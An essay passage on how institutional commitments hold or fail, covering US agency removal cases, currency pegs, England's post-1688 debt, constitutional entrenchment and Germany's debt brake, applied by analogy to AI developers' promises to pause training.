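In October 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Humphrey was two years into a seven-year term, and the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Roosevelt cited none of these grounds in his one-line letter. Humphrey died soon afterward, and the executor of his estate sued for the unpaid salary.

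The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). It reasoned that the FTC mainly assisted Congress and the courts and exercised no part of the president's executive power. The Court also made a version of Majone's argument, that officials cannot be relied on to resist someone who can dismiss them at will.

The ruling's penalty was trivial. The government had to pay about four months of Humphrey's salary, and he never got his seat back. Yet Congress relied on the ruling to create dozens of agencies, and presidents hardly ever challenged them. According to the dissent in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court took up the protection of such commissions again only once in the next ninety years, in 1958. The ruling may have deterred presidents, but they also had little need to test it. A president can now name the FTC's chair, and gains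 a majority as members' terms run out.

Meanwhile, the legal basis for the protection weakened. In 1988 the Court acknowledged that the FTC's powers had been at least partly executive even in 1935. In 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend the protection to new kinds of agencies.

### Two rulings on June 29, 2026

In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of any fault. A district court ruled for Slaughter in July, but the Supreme Court suspended that ruling on September 22 (docket *No. 25-332*), so she was out of office for most of the case.

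She lost six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises it. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them under some 80 statutes, so Roberts did not think the case was close. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. It gave no weight to Congress's long reliance on the precedent, and argued that shielding an agency from the president often just makes it more obedient to Congress.

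Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that the FTC's other safeguards depended on protection from dismissal. The law gives members seven-year terms and reserves at least two of the five seats for people outside the largest party, but these rules do little when a president can dismiss members at any time.

The Court decided *Trump v. Cook* the same morning. In August 2025, Trump had told Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, that he was removing her over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office, which she denies. The law lets the president remove governors only "for cause". Lower courts kept her in office while she sued, and the Supreme Court refused, by five to four, to lift their order.

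The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that courts may review a president's claim to have cause and may keep a governor in office during the review. The president must also give the governor notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, which Trump had not done for Cook. The government had argued that no court could review his decision. Chief Justice Roberts replied that this would make the protection "little more than at-will employment", Roll Call reported.

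The majority treated the Federal Reserve as a special case because it follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that the president did not control. This is the weakest part of the two rulings. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* notes that the Court's theory of executive power would, by its terms, seem to cover the Federal Reserve too. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions. When the Court set the Federal Reserve apart from other agencies in a 2025 order, Justice Elena Kagan objected that its independence had the same constitutional basis as theirs, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said* (2025). Her view has some historical support, because in 1935 Congress waited for the decision in *Humphrey's Executor* before it confirmed the governors' protection.

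The ruling also did not settle Cook's own case. The Court left "cause" largely undefined, and a president can still dismiss a governor by establishing cause more carefully, as Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) pointed out. By August the administration was trying again to remove her. In October Trump set up a committee to investigate her, with a hearing at the White House, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Cook has declined to attend, and her lawyers called the process unfair and its outcome predetermined, ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported in November. The hearing is now due on December 14.

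### How long protection lasts once someone contests it

| | Humphrey | Slaughter | Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | October 1933 | March 2025 | August 2025 |
| Reason given | None | The administration's priorities | Alleged mortgage fraud |
| Time until the Supreme Court ruled | About 20 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| In office during that time | No | Only briefly | Yes |
| Result | Back pay for the estate | The dismissal stands | She stays while the case continues |

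Trump dismissed Slaughter from the FTC within the first few months of his second term, although the law had restricted the dismissal of commissioners for 110 years. A protection's age is therefore a poor guide to its strength, especially if nobody powerful has recently wanted to break it.

For a halt in AI training, the most important row is the one on who stayed in office. Suppose a company dismisses its panel on the first day of a six-month halt and restarts the training run. A court that rules for the panel ten or twenty months later can award money, as in Humphrey's case, but the model will be finished. Protection like Cook's would be enough, even if she eventually loses, because she was still voting on interest rates more than a year after the president tried to remove her. Her case is a fair example of the delay that Rogoff relied on to protect a delegate, though it required a court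 willing to act within weeks.

The same nine justices decided both cases, so access to an outside court cannot by itself explain the different outcomes. The harm a dismissal could do probably played a part. According to Reuters' *Supreme Court rejects Trump’s bid to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026), no president had tried to remove a Federal Reserve official since the central bank's creation in 1913. The ABA Journal noted that businesses and markets followed the case closely. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, whose vote was needed for the majority, warned that uncertainty about the Federal Reserve's independence could destabilize the economy. The majority even ruled on a constitutional question that the government had not raised, because leaving it open would "sow doubt" about the institution.

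Slaughter had no comparable audience, because her dismissal was unlikely to move interest rates and consumers who benefit from the FTC's work seldom know who its members are. This fits Posen's argument that a central bank's independence depends on powerful groups willing to defend it. But two cases are too few to separate the effect of public attention from that of legal history, and one changed vote would have reversed the result in *Cook*.

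An official who keeps her job may still suffer a great deal for it. Cook has faced more than a year of litigation and investigation, and other governors can see this. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned that a president could intimidate the Federal Reserve's members into doing what he wants.

The rulings also limit what Congress could do about AI. The dissent in *Slaughter* lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies likely to lose their independence. A new federal agency that could order companies to stop training AI models would write and enforce rules much as the FTC does, so the president could probably dismiss its leaders at will. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, says the decision makes similar arguments possible about lower-ranking officials.

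Delegation can even backfire. Congress gave commissions broad powers on the understanding that presidents would not control them. Now that commissioners have lost their protection from dismissal, the president directs commissions that still have those powers.

### Protecting a panel inside a company

A private company can normally dismiss anyone it appoints. The Supreme Court's rulings don't apply to it, so it is free to promise a panel more protection than Congress can now give most commissioners. But it has to create that protection by contract, whereas Cook's came from a statute, and courts are generally reluctant to make an employer keep someone it no longer wants, so they usually award damages instead. A panel member with three years left at $400,000 a year might win $1.2 million, which is about an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

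A better contract would copy the features that kept Cook in office. Members would keep their posts and powers until an outside arbitrator confirmed that the company had good cause to remove them. The contract would define cause narrowly and exclude disagreement over a halt. It would also require the company to pay members' legal costs in advance and to announce any attempted dismissal the same day, so that employees, customers and legislators could react before the arbitrator ruled.

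The contract should also say what happens to the panel's powers if the protection from dismissal fails. After *Slaughter*, those powers would pass to whoever dismissed the panel. A company could instead agree that a halt continues until a full panel, with replacements chosen by someone outside the company, votes to lift it. Dismissing the panel would then prolong the halt. Managers could still ignore the contract, so someone outside the company would need the legal right to enforce it.

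## Currency pegs and currency boards that held or collapsed

A government that pegs its currency promises to exchange it for a foreign currency at a fixed price, and anyone who holds the currency can test that promise by asking for the exchange. Governments with a record of inflation use pegs to borrow another central bank's credibility. If a country fixes its currency to the German mark, its prices can't rise much faster than Germany's for long, because its exports would become too expensive to sell. Wage-setters who distrust their own central bank but trust Germany's may then ask for smaller raises.

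A currency board is a stricter arrangement that exchanges local money at a fixed rate and holds foreign reserves worth at least as much as all the local money it has issued. *Currency Boards* explains that an ordinary central bank holds domestic assets, such as loans to its own government, as well as foreign reserves. A strict board holds only foreign assets, so it can't print money to cover a budget deficit or rescue a failing bank. Its reserves don't cover ordinary bank deposits, which are usually several times larger than the money the board has issued.

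### How a peg breaks

In the simplest case, the central bank runs out of foreign currency. Suppose people want to hold 100 units of local money, and the central bank has 40 in reserves and 60 in loans to the government. The government borrows to cover its deficit, so the loans grow by 10 percent a year. People don't want the extra money and exchange it at the central bank for foreign currency. At this rate the reserves would last more than five years.

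*A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (Krugman 1979) explains why the reserves will run out sooner. Once the peg ends, the currency will lose 10 percent of its value each year, so people will want to hold less of it, say 80 rather than 100. After three years the loans have grown to 80 and the reserves fallen to 20. Everyone then exchanges the 20 they no longer want, and the reserves are gone in a day. Nobody waits, because anyone still holding too much local money after that would take a sudden loss.

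Obstfeld (1994), in *The Logic of Currency Crises*, objected that this model leaves out the government's options, such as borrowing more reserves, raising interest rates or cutting spending. Obstfeld and Rogoff (1995), in *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates*, argued that rich countries easily have the resources to defeat almost any attack. But the defense can badly damage the economy if investors doubt that the government will persist, so the outcome depends on how much damage the government will accept.

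One of Obstfeld's models adapts the earlier inflation model by replacing inflation with devaluation and adding a fixed cost of devaluing, which represents embarrassment and lost trust. With the earlier numbers (a = 1, λ = 0.5, k = 4) and a fixed cost of 2, a surprise devaluation would not be worth its cost if wage-setters trust the peg and ask for no extra wages. If they expect a 2 percent devaluation, they ask for 2 percent higher wages. Output would then fall 2 percent below normal if the government held the peg, because the country's goods would have become too expensive.

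| | Loss if the government holds the peg | Loss if it devalues |
|---|---|---|
| Wage-setters trust the peg | 4 | 4.67 |
| Wage-setters expect a 2 percent devaluation | 9 | 8 |

The same government keeps the peg if people trust it and abandons the peg if they don't. Either belief turns out to be correct.

A cost of leaving above 3 would prevent this, because the government would hold the peg even when people doubted it. But a high cost does less against a real recession. An unexpected slump of about 0.9 percent of output would break a trusted peg if the cost were 2, and a slump of about 2.5 percent would break it if the cost were 3.5. The government's loss at the point where it leaves rises from 6 to 10.5, so it leaves less often but in a worse state.

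*Explaining the Duration of Exchange-Rate Pegs*, by Klein and Marion, models a policymaker who weighs the political damage from devaluing against the growing harm from a misaligned currency. In data on 16 Latin American countries and Jamaica from 1957 to 1991, they found that the real exchange rate, which measures how expensive a country's goods are abroad, significantly influenced how long pegs lasted.

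In principle, a penalty for leaving a peg can act as an escape clause, like the penalty for overruling a central banker in Lohmann's design. Obstfeld warned that this is hard to arrange, because people's guesses about when the government will leave affect when it does. In his numerical example, the same government devalues in about a third of possible circumstances if people are fairly trusting, and in almost nine-tenths if they are not.

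Doubt about a peg can also weaken it through interest rates. Investors who expect a devaluation demand higher interest, and a government that must soon refinance its debts has to pay it. A government with long-term debt can wait for the panic to pass.

When investors attacked Sweden's currency peg in September 1992, the central bank borrowed reserves and raised its overnight lending rate to 500 percent a year, and the attack subsided. Investors attacked again in November, and this time the bank raised rates only modestly. It sold foreign currency worth more than 160 billion kronor in six days and then let the krona float. Obstfeld argues that the government had already taken all the economic pain it could, and that the first defense had left it less able to mount a second. Unemployment had more than doubled, the banks were in trouble, and keeping the peg no longer did as much to show that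 Sweden was ready to join the European Community.

### How long pegs last

Obstfeld and Rogoff concluded that, apart from some very small or dependent economies and oil states, "literally only a handful" of countries in 1995 had kept a tight peg for five years. Klein and Shambaugh (2006), in *The Nature of Exchange Rate Regimes*, found that long-lived pegs were unusually rare around that time. In their sample of about 125 countries, an average of 17 had pegs at least five years old between 1994 and 1998, but 36 did by 2000. Still, the median peg between 1973 and 2004 lasted two years, and only about 30 percent lasted five. A peg that had survived for three years had a better than 85 percent chance of surviving another year.

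Pegs have since become more durable. Bleaney and Tian (2017), in *Are Fixed Exchange Rates Still a Mirage?*, found that changes in the fixed rate were less than half as common in 2000–2016 as in 1980–1999, and that the previous year's inflation was the most consistent predictor of a change. Pegs that had lasted longer were less likely to change, but this pattern disappeared when they compared each country only with itself at other times. A long record may therefore be a sign that a country can easily keep a peg, while doing little to help it keep one.

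### Britain in September 1992

In 1985, when Britain was considering joining the European exchange rate mechanism (ERM), the finance minister, Nigel Lawson, thought membership would increase confidence in the pound. But he warned Margaret Thatcher that markets could test the government's resolve, which would probably mean higher interest rates, according to OMFIF's *Treasury documents reveal warnings on UK exchange rate mishaps* (2023). Britain joined in October 1990 and promised to keep the pound above about 2.78 marks.

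Germany then kept its interest rates high to control inflation after reunification. Britain was in recession, with unemployment near 10 percent, and wanted lower rates, but cutting them below Germany's would have weakened the pound. European countries had also removed most controls on moving money abroad, as the Economics Observatory notes, so investors could sell a weak currency quickly. On September 10, 1992, Prime Minister John Major said that devaluing would betray the country's future.

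Six days later the government raised interest rates from 10 to 12 percent and then announced 15 percent. Investors kept selling pounds, and Britain left the ERM that evening. Borrowing pounds at 15 percent a year cost less than 0.3 percent a week, whereas the pound fell by about 10 percent in the weeks after Britain left. At Sweden's 500 percent, borrowing cost almost 10 percent a week. Britain could also have raised rates further, but most British mortgages had variable rates, so millions of households would have had higher mortgage payments.

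*Britain's Last Currency Crisis* reports that the Bank of England spent $22 billion of reserves. The Herald's *John Major's government hid cost of Black Wednesday* puts the total for August and September at almost $40 billion. The Bank received pounds in return, so it did not lose most of that money. HM Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) put the loss at £3.3 billion, or about £57 per person.

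Investors seem not to have expected Britain to leave the Exchange Rate Mechanism for most of the time it was a member. Obstfeld calculates that a German who kept money in pounds from October 1990 to October 1992 earned 1.67 percent a year, compared with 9.56 percent at home, a gap nobody would knowingly have accepted. But Banque de France's *Imported or Home Grown?* describes daily data on central banks' currency purchases that show pressure on European currencies growing well before Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in June 1992, which many accounts treat as the start of the crisis. Investors' doubts probably ended a peg that had already become costly to keep.

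Leaving the peg did Britain's economy more good than harm. The government cut interest rates to 6 percent by January 1993, output recovered, and Britain adopted an inflation target, but the Conservative Party lost its reputation for economic competence. The peg had been a reasonable promise when Britain joined, but few people foresaw how long Germany would keep its rates high, and Britain had no agreed way to leave when circumstances changed.

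### Argentina's convertibility law

Argentina made its peg much harder to abandon. Inflation had averaged more than 2,000 percent a year in 1989 and 1990. The convertibility law fixed the exchange rate against the dollar from April 1991, and the rate became one peso to the dollar when Argentina introduced a new currency in January 1992. The law also required the central bank to back its money with reserves. Up to a third of the backing could be Argentine government bonds payable in dollars, so the system was not quite a strict currency board. By 1994 inflation was about 4 percent.

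The law also let people make contracts in dollars. Banks lent dollars to families and firms that earned pesos, and by 2001 most bank loans and deposits were in dollars. Because a devaluation would have ruined many of the borrowers, these debts made the peg more believable, which encouraged people to borrow even more dollars. The debts probably helped the peg survive 1995, when a crisis in Mexico frightened Argentine depositors into withdrawing their money.

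A recession began in Argentina in 1998. Brazil, a major customer, devalued in January 1999, and the dollar was rising against other currencies, so Argentine goods became expensive abroad. The government could not devalue, so wages and prices had to fall instead, and they fell slowly. In August 2001 Congress passed a law declaring bank deposits untouchable. By late 2001 unemployment was above 18 percent. On December 1, to stop a run on the banks, the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. Dozens of people died in the protests that followed, the president resigned, and the country stopped paying most of its public debt.

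Argentina's Congress ended convertibility on January 6, 2002. The government then converted dollar bank loans into pesos at one to one and dollar deposits at 1.40 pesos to the dollar. By the end of June, a dollar cost about 3.80 pesos. At that rate, and before later adjustments for inflation, a saver with $10,000 in the bank had a claim worth about $3,700, and a borrower who had owed $10,000 owed about $2,600. Banks lost money because their deposits were converted at a higher rate than their loans, and the government gave them bonds to make up the difference. The conversion did not cover contracts under foreign law, which the government had no power to rewrite. Output fell by about 11 percent in 2002.

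The dollar contracts raised the cost of leaving the peg, but savers, borrowers and taxpayers paid most of it, rather than the officials who had made the promise. Britain's debts were mostly in pounds, so breaking its own peg did not cause comparable losses.

### The Swiss franc floor

Switzerland, unlike Britain, was trying to stop its currency from rising. During the euro crisis, frightened investors bought francs, and the strong franc hurt Swiss exporters. On September 6, 2011, the Swiss National Bank promised not to let the euro fall below 1.20 francs and said it would buy unlimited amounts of foreign currency. It could keep that promise for as long as it liked, because it only had to create francs and sell them.

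Major's promise to defend the pound's peg no matter what encouraged investors to test it, since Britain could run short of marks and of public patience. The Swiss promise to cap the franc discouraged such tests for a time, and the central bank, which bought foreign currency heavily in 2012, bought hardly any in 2013. A promise to hold a peg no matter what seems to invite an attack mainly when outsiders can see what the promiser will run out of.

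Krugman pointed out that a government holding its currency down may eventually find the inflation unacceptable. Swiss inflation was around zero, but the Swiss National Bank was worried that it would lose heavily on its foreign assets if the franc rose. By the end of 2014 those assets were worth about 500 billion francs, more than three-quarters of a year's national output. The European Central Bank was also about to start buying bonds on a large scale, which would push the euro down further.

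On January 12, 2015, the Swiss National Bank's vice-chairman said that its floor under the euro had to remain the cornerstone of its policy, but the bank abandoned the floor three days later. The euro briefly fell below 0.90 francs and then settled near 1.00. Several currency brokers failed or needed rescuing. The bank lost 23 billion francs that year, though the Swiss economy kept growing.

A central bank that plans to drop a peg can't admit it, because investors would rush to trade at the old rate before it changed. It will say it is keeping the peg whether it intends to keep it for ten years or three days, so investors learned nothing from the vice-chairman's reassurance.

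### Hong Kong and Bulgaria

Hong Kong has kept its currency close to 7.80 to the US dollar since October 17, 1983. It adopted the rate after fears about the territory's return to China had made the currency collapse. During the Asian crisis, in October 1997, overnight interest rates reached nearly 300 percent. In August 1998 some investors bet against both the currency and the stock market, expecting high interest rates to push share prices down. The government spent about $15 billion on shares, and those investors lost money.

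The defense hurt Hong Kong's economy. Output fell by almost 6 percent in 1998, home prices lost more than 60 percent of their value by 2003, and consumer prices fell for over five years. Hong Kong could bear this partly because it had large reserves and almost no public debt. Its leaders also did not have to win a general election, so the unemployed could not vote them out as they could in Britain. No statute fixes Hong Kong's rate at 7.80, whereas Argentina's peg had firmer legal protection but lasted less than eleven years.

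Bulgaria adopted a currency board on July 1, 1997, after a banking collapse in which prices more than tripled in a month. It fixed the lev to the German mark and later to the euro, at 1.95583 leva per euro. The government kept its debt low, and it kept the board after the 2008 financial crisis even though unemployment rose to about 13 percent. Bulgaria adopted the euro at the same rate on January 1, 2026, so nobody gained by withdrawing money beforehand. Estonia and Lithuania had ended their boards the same way, in 2011 and 2015.

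A planned exit can end in a floating currency rather than a stronger commitment. Poland gradually widened its currency's trading band through the 1990s and let the currency float in April 2000 without a crisis. Smooth exits like this don't prove that planning prevents damage, because a government in the middle of a panic has no time to plan. But Argentina could have loosened its peg during calmer years in the mid-1990s, and had little reason to try because the peg was working.

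### A developer's reserves

An AI developer that halts training can run out of cash and lose its lead over rivals. Suppose a developer has $15 billion in cash and, during a halt, spends $1.5 billion a month more than it earns. Its cash will last ten months. But if its nearest rival is four months behind, its lead will last only four, and a six-month halt will leave it two months behind the rival.

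A developer that has to raise money every few months is like a government whose debts fall due soon, because investors can refuse to continue when it most needs the money. A developer that had raised two years' money in advance, on terms that did not let investors withdraw it during a halt, could ignore them for a while. Before relying on a pause promise, outsiders would want to know how many months of a halt the developer could fund. But The Herald reports that the British government concealed the true state of its reserves during the crisis, and a developer under pressure would have the same motive to hide its finances.

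The developer also needs managers and owners who will tolerate the loss, as Hong Kong's government did. A company that has just been through a painful halt may be less willing to go through another, just as Sweden was less willing to defend its peg again in November 1992. The company's rivals will probably also have caught up in the meantime.

In an attack on a pause, large customers would sign with a rival, senior researchers would take other jobs, and investors would decline to invest more. Each departure would make the next more likely, since nobody wants to be left at a company that is falling behind. As in Krugman's model, the rush could start well before the reserves were gone.

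Credibility makes a peg easier to maintain, but it could make a pause harder to maintain. Investors attack a peg because they think the government will abandon it, whereas customers and investors would leave a paused developer because they expected the pause to last. If they expected training to resume within weeks, most of them would stay.

Rivals' doubt weakens a halt, as doubt about a peg weakens the peg in a currency crisis. As in the assurance game, a rival that expects the halt to collapse keeps training. That shrinks the developer's lead and makes the halt harder to sustain.

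The largest difference is that no speculator profits directly when a pause ends. Speculators who borrowed pounds and bought marks in September 1992 could add to the pressure on the peg by borrowing more, and they made money because it broke. A rival of a paused developer would prefer the pause to last. The nearest equivalent is an investor who buys the developer's shares cheaply during the pause and then presses its managers to end it, but only an investor with enough votes could do that.

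This spares a developer the sudden attacks that broke many pegs, but it also means that nobody tests the promise until the trigger arrives. A government that has pegged its currency must keep its promise every day, and it can learn from a small attack that its reserves are too low. A developer could go years without discovering that it can't afford to halt.

Intense competition may lead a developer to break its pause promise despite a large penalty, so it matters who would bear that penalty. If the developer has to forfeit a deposit to someone outside the company, the company bears the loss. If it encourages legislators to shelve a bill because of its promise, a breach also does more damage, but the public bears much of it, as Argentine savers did when the country's currency board collapsed.

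To plan its exit from a halt, a developer would have to say beforehand what evidence will end the halt, who will judge that evidence and how the company will pay for the months in between. Customers who knew that a halt would probably last six months might wait. If a developer comes to think it can't keep its promise, withdrawing it well before the trigger would probably do less harm than breaking it afterward. This is one possible defense of Anthropic's withdrawal in February 2026. Unlike a central bank abandoning a peg, a developer can give notice without starting a rush to exchange money at the old rate.

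## Constitutional limits and how they are changed

Argentina's Congress could end convertibility quickly because the peg rested on an ordinary law. The automatic budget cuts in the United States also rested on one. Constitutional rules are supposed to be harder to undo because changing them often requires a two-thirds vote or the consent of a second body. The best-known argument that such limits make promises credible is about the debts of English kings.

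### England's debts before and after 1688

In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but did not repay the principal until 1628. The Stuart kings often used threats to obtain loans, and they dismissed judges who ruled against them. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, point out that these kings had good reason to protect their reputation as borrowers, since they would need more loans. But a ruler who might lose his throne in a war cares little about loans ten years away. His discount factor falls, so his concern for his reputation gives lenders less protection when they need it.

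In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and took firm control of taxation. The king now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and he soon lost the power to dismiss judges at will. In 1694 a group of lenders advanced the government £1.2 million and became the Bank of England, which managed the government's loan accounts.

North and Weingast argue that both sides had reason to keep this bargain. Parliament granted William enough tax revenue to fight France, which took away much of his motive to cheat lenders. He also knew that Parliament's supporters had removed two kings.

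Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, or from 2–3 percent of national income to about 40 percent. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 6–8 percent at the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s. North and Weingast concluded that lenders offered far more money on better terms because they no longer expected the government to default.

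### Was it Parliament's veto?

Sussman and Yafeh (2006) read the interest rates differently. In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, they found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. British rates moved together with Dutch rates and were no lower than those of European countries that protected property less well. They concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

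In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) replies that interest rates are a poor test. Lenders who distrust a government mostly lend it less, because charging more would make default more attractive. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, and by 1715 it had £29.6 million. This is a reasonable answer, although the wars also gave the government much more reason to borrow.

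Cox also disagrees with North and Weingast about how the reform worked. They credit Parliament with a veto over default, but a veto can't prevent a default when the tax set aside for a loan brings in too little. Lenders then lose money unless the king and Parliament agree on a new tax, so either one can cause a default by doing nothing.

In Cox's view, Parliament's real gain was control over new loans and over how long each tax lasted. It granted William the customs duties for six months, then for six more, then for a year. Cox estimates that revenue Parliament could soon cut off made up 69 percent of the crown's income under William, compared with 7 percent under James II.

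For an AI company, it therefore matters what happens when the parties fail to agree. In a deadlock, training continues if an outside panel has to approve a halt, but stops if the panel has to approve further training. A company could accept a limit like William's by giving an outside trustee control of its computers and having the trustee grant access for three months at a time.

It also matters who holds the veto. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, notes that most members of Parliament were landowners, who could have gained from a default through lower land taxes. Financiers held only 10 to 15 percent of the seats in the House of Commons. The Whig party protected them by uniting them with landowners who wanted religious toleration, a Protestant succession and an active policy against France. Whig landowners voted to tax themselves to service the debt, and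 the financiers supported them on the other issues.

The Tories, who disliked both the debt and the land tax, took over the ministry in 1710 and then won the House of Commons. Between July and early November, Bank of England shares fell by 20 percent. The government had to pay more for long-term loans, and in 1711 it converted short-term navy debts into shares of the new South Sea Company without the creditors' consent. Stasavage estimates that interest rates were about 2 percentage points lower when the Whigs held both houses than when the Tories did, though the estimate rests on a small number of loans. *Partisan politics and public debt* (Stasavage 2007) dates the consolidation of the financial revolution to 1715, when a long period of Whig rule began.

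Parliament had its veto throughout these years, so the veto alone cannot explain the changes in credibility. In 1715, French reformers proposed limiting the monarchy because they wanted to repudiate the royal debt. A second body protects a promise only if its members would lose if it were broken, or if they need the support of people who would. At an AI company, those who most want a strict pause rule will probably hold few of the votes, so they would need allies, as the English financiers did.

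### Who ties the rope

North and Weingast describe a Parliament that constrained the king. Many writers have instead described constitutions as a way for a whole society to bind itself, as Ulysses did. The philosopher Baruch Spinoza made this comparison in the seventeenth century, in a passage that the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster quotes at length in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Elster had taken a similar view in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), where he gave independent central banks as an example and suggested that voters use fixed election dates to protect themselves against their own impulsiveness.

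Elster later changed his mind. In the self-critical essay *Ulises revisitado*, he writes that no electorate ever did such a thing, and that politicians' motives probably explain fixed terms better than voters' motives. The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that people in politics only ever try to bind others. Elster thought this was too strong but closer to the truth than his own earlier view.

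One of Elster's examples is the French constitution of 1791. Louis XVI had twice brought troops near the assembly that was writing it, so the assembly barred him from stationing soldiers within about 59 kilometers of the legislature without its consent. The king had no part in making that rule. Elster also imagines an assembly in which 51 percent of the members want to protect property but expect to lose their majority. With 51 percent of the vote, they can pass a rule that later majorities will need 67 percent to remove.

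His other objection is that a society has nobody outside it to enforce its commitments. A person who wants to protect an inheritance from himself can put it in an account that the bank will not open for a year. A nation has no such bank, apart from international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, and its politicians can always act outside the constitution. In *Parchment and Politics*, the legal scholar Daryl Levinson raises the same problem with comparing constitutions to Ulysses's ropes. He asks what would make a popular president obey a limit that gets in the way.

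Elster still accepts that people sometimes bind themselves through a constitution. In 1989 and 1990, Hungary's lawmakers created a constitutional court that could strike down their own laws. Amending the constitution took a two-thirds vote in parliament, a rule meant to require broad agreement. But in 2010 the Fidesz party won 53 percent of the vote and, under Hungary's electoral system, more than two-thirds of the seats, so it could amend the constitution alone. It did so to restrict the court's powers, and replaced the constitution the following year.

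A frontier developer is in a better position than a nation on one of these points. It has courts, legislatures and other companies outside it, so it can use law or contract to give someone else the power to enforce its promise. Elster's other point probably does apply to it. The directors who adopt a pause rule may have left by the time it is triggered, and their successors may feel bound by somebody else's promise, which may be what the people who wrote the rule wanted.

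### How long entrenched rules last

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, puts the typical lifespan of national constitutions written since 1789 at 19 years. By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson had proposed in 1789 that every constitution expire after 19 years, so that no generation would bind the next.

They also found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are reasonably easy to amend, fairly detailed, and written with broad participation. Countries that could not adjust a constitution often replaced it. Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped write France's 1848 constitution, had similar worries. According to Elster, he compared the French to madmen whom it is safer not to tie up, in case the restraint enrages them. A pause rule that made no allowance for a faulty test could provoke managers in the same way.

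Many of the changes in this record came from coups, wars and revolutions, so the 19-year figure is not a forecast of how long company charters will last. It also averages over years when nobody wanted to break the rules.

Countries make their constitutions hard to amend in different ways. Norway requires one parliament to propose an amendment and a later one to adopt it, while Canada requires the federal parliament and every province to agree before it changes the amendment procedure itself. Ginsburg and Melton (2015) found that the formal difficulty of amending a constitution was a poor predictor of how often a country amended it. How often the country had amended its previous constitution was a better predictor, which they took as evidence of an "amendment culture", a shared attitude toward changing the rules.

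Strict amendment rules may still work despite this evidence. A country whose politicians are eager to amend the constitution may adopt a strict procedure for that reason, and then amend no less often than a country with an easy procedure and less eager politicians. But the evidence does suggest that, when judging a safety framework, the number of times a company has already loosened its commitments may be a better predictor of whether it will do so again than the clause on how it can change them.

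### Presidents who want another term

Term limits are a close parallel to pause promises because they require something of a leader only on a known date, when complying is hardest. Mila Versteeg and colleagues surveyed presidents around the world from 2000 onward in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020). About a third of those who reached the end of their permitted time in office tried to stay longer.

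Most of these leaders tried to amend the constitution. Others adopted a new one and claimed that their earlier terms no longer counted, or asked a court to reinterpret the limit. None ignored the constitution. In Bolivia, President Evo Morales lost a 2016 referendum on whether he could run again, but the following year the constitutional court ruled that the limit violated his human rights. A company that wanted to escape its pause promise would probably also follow its own procedures, and might conclude that the promise did not cover its model.

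About a third of the attempts failed, usually because of public resistance. When Burkina Faso's parliament was about to vote on another term for Blaise Compaoré in 2014, protesters set fire to the building and he fled the country. Courts stopped very few presidents, though Colombia's constitutional court did block a referendum in 2010 that could have given Álvaro Uribe a third term.

A breach of a term limit is easy to see because everyone knows the date, and rivals in the president's own party have a reason to resist it because they lose their chance at the job if he stays. A pause promise usually has neither advantage. The public may not know that a model has crossed the threshold, and nobody inside the company is waiting to take over when the halt begins. Even a visible breach may meet no resistance if one organization controls everyone whose consent is needed. In 2018, for example, China's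 legislature removed the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2.

### Germany's debt brake

In 2009, after the financial crisis, Germany wrote a limit on government borrowing into its constitution. The limit, known as the debt brake, took full effect for the federal government in 2016. It caps the federal deficit at 0.35 percent of national income, adjusted for the state of the economy. In recent years, the cap has been about €15 billion. Changing the rule requires two-thirds of the Bundestag, the elected lower house, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments.

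The rule has an escape clause that lets a majority of the Bundestag's members suspend the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control, if they also adopt a repayment plan. Parliament did this during the pandemic and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But when the government moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing authority into a climate fund, opposition members sued, and the Federal Constitutional Court canceled the transfer in November 2023. The governing coalition could not agree on how to manage without the money, and it collapsed in a dispute over the budget in November 2024.

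The limit had clearly held until then, though keeping it had done considerable political damage. Friedrich Merz, the leader of the conservative opposition, campaigned on keeping it and won the February 2025 election. Within two weeks he agreed with the Social Democrats to loosen it, citing doubts about whether the United States would continue to defend Europe.

Two parties outside the agreement, the far-right Alternative for Germany and the Left, could have blocked the amendment in the new Bundestag, where they had won 216 of the 630 seats, just over the third needed. Merz and his partners therefore recalled the old Bundestag, which had legal authority until the new one met on March 25. The Constitutional Court refused to stop them. On March 18 the outgoing members passed the amendment with more than 500 votes, above the 489 required, and the Bundesrat approved it three days later.

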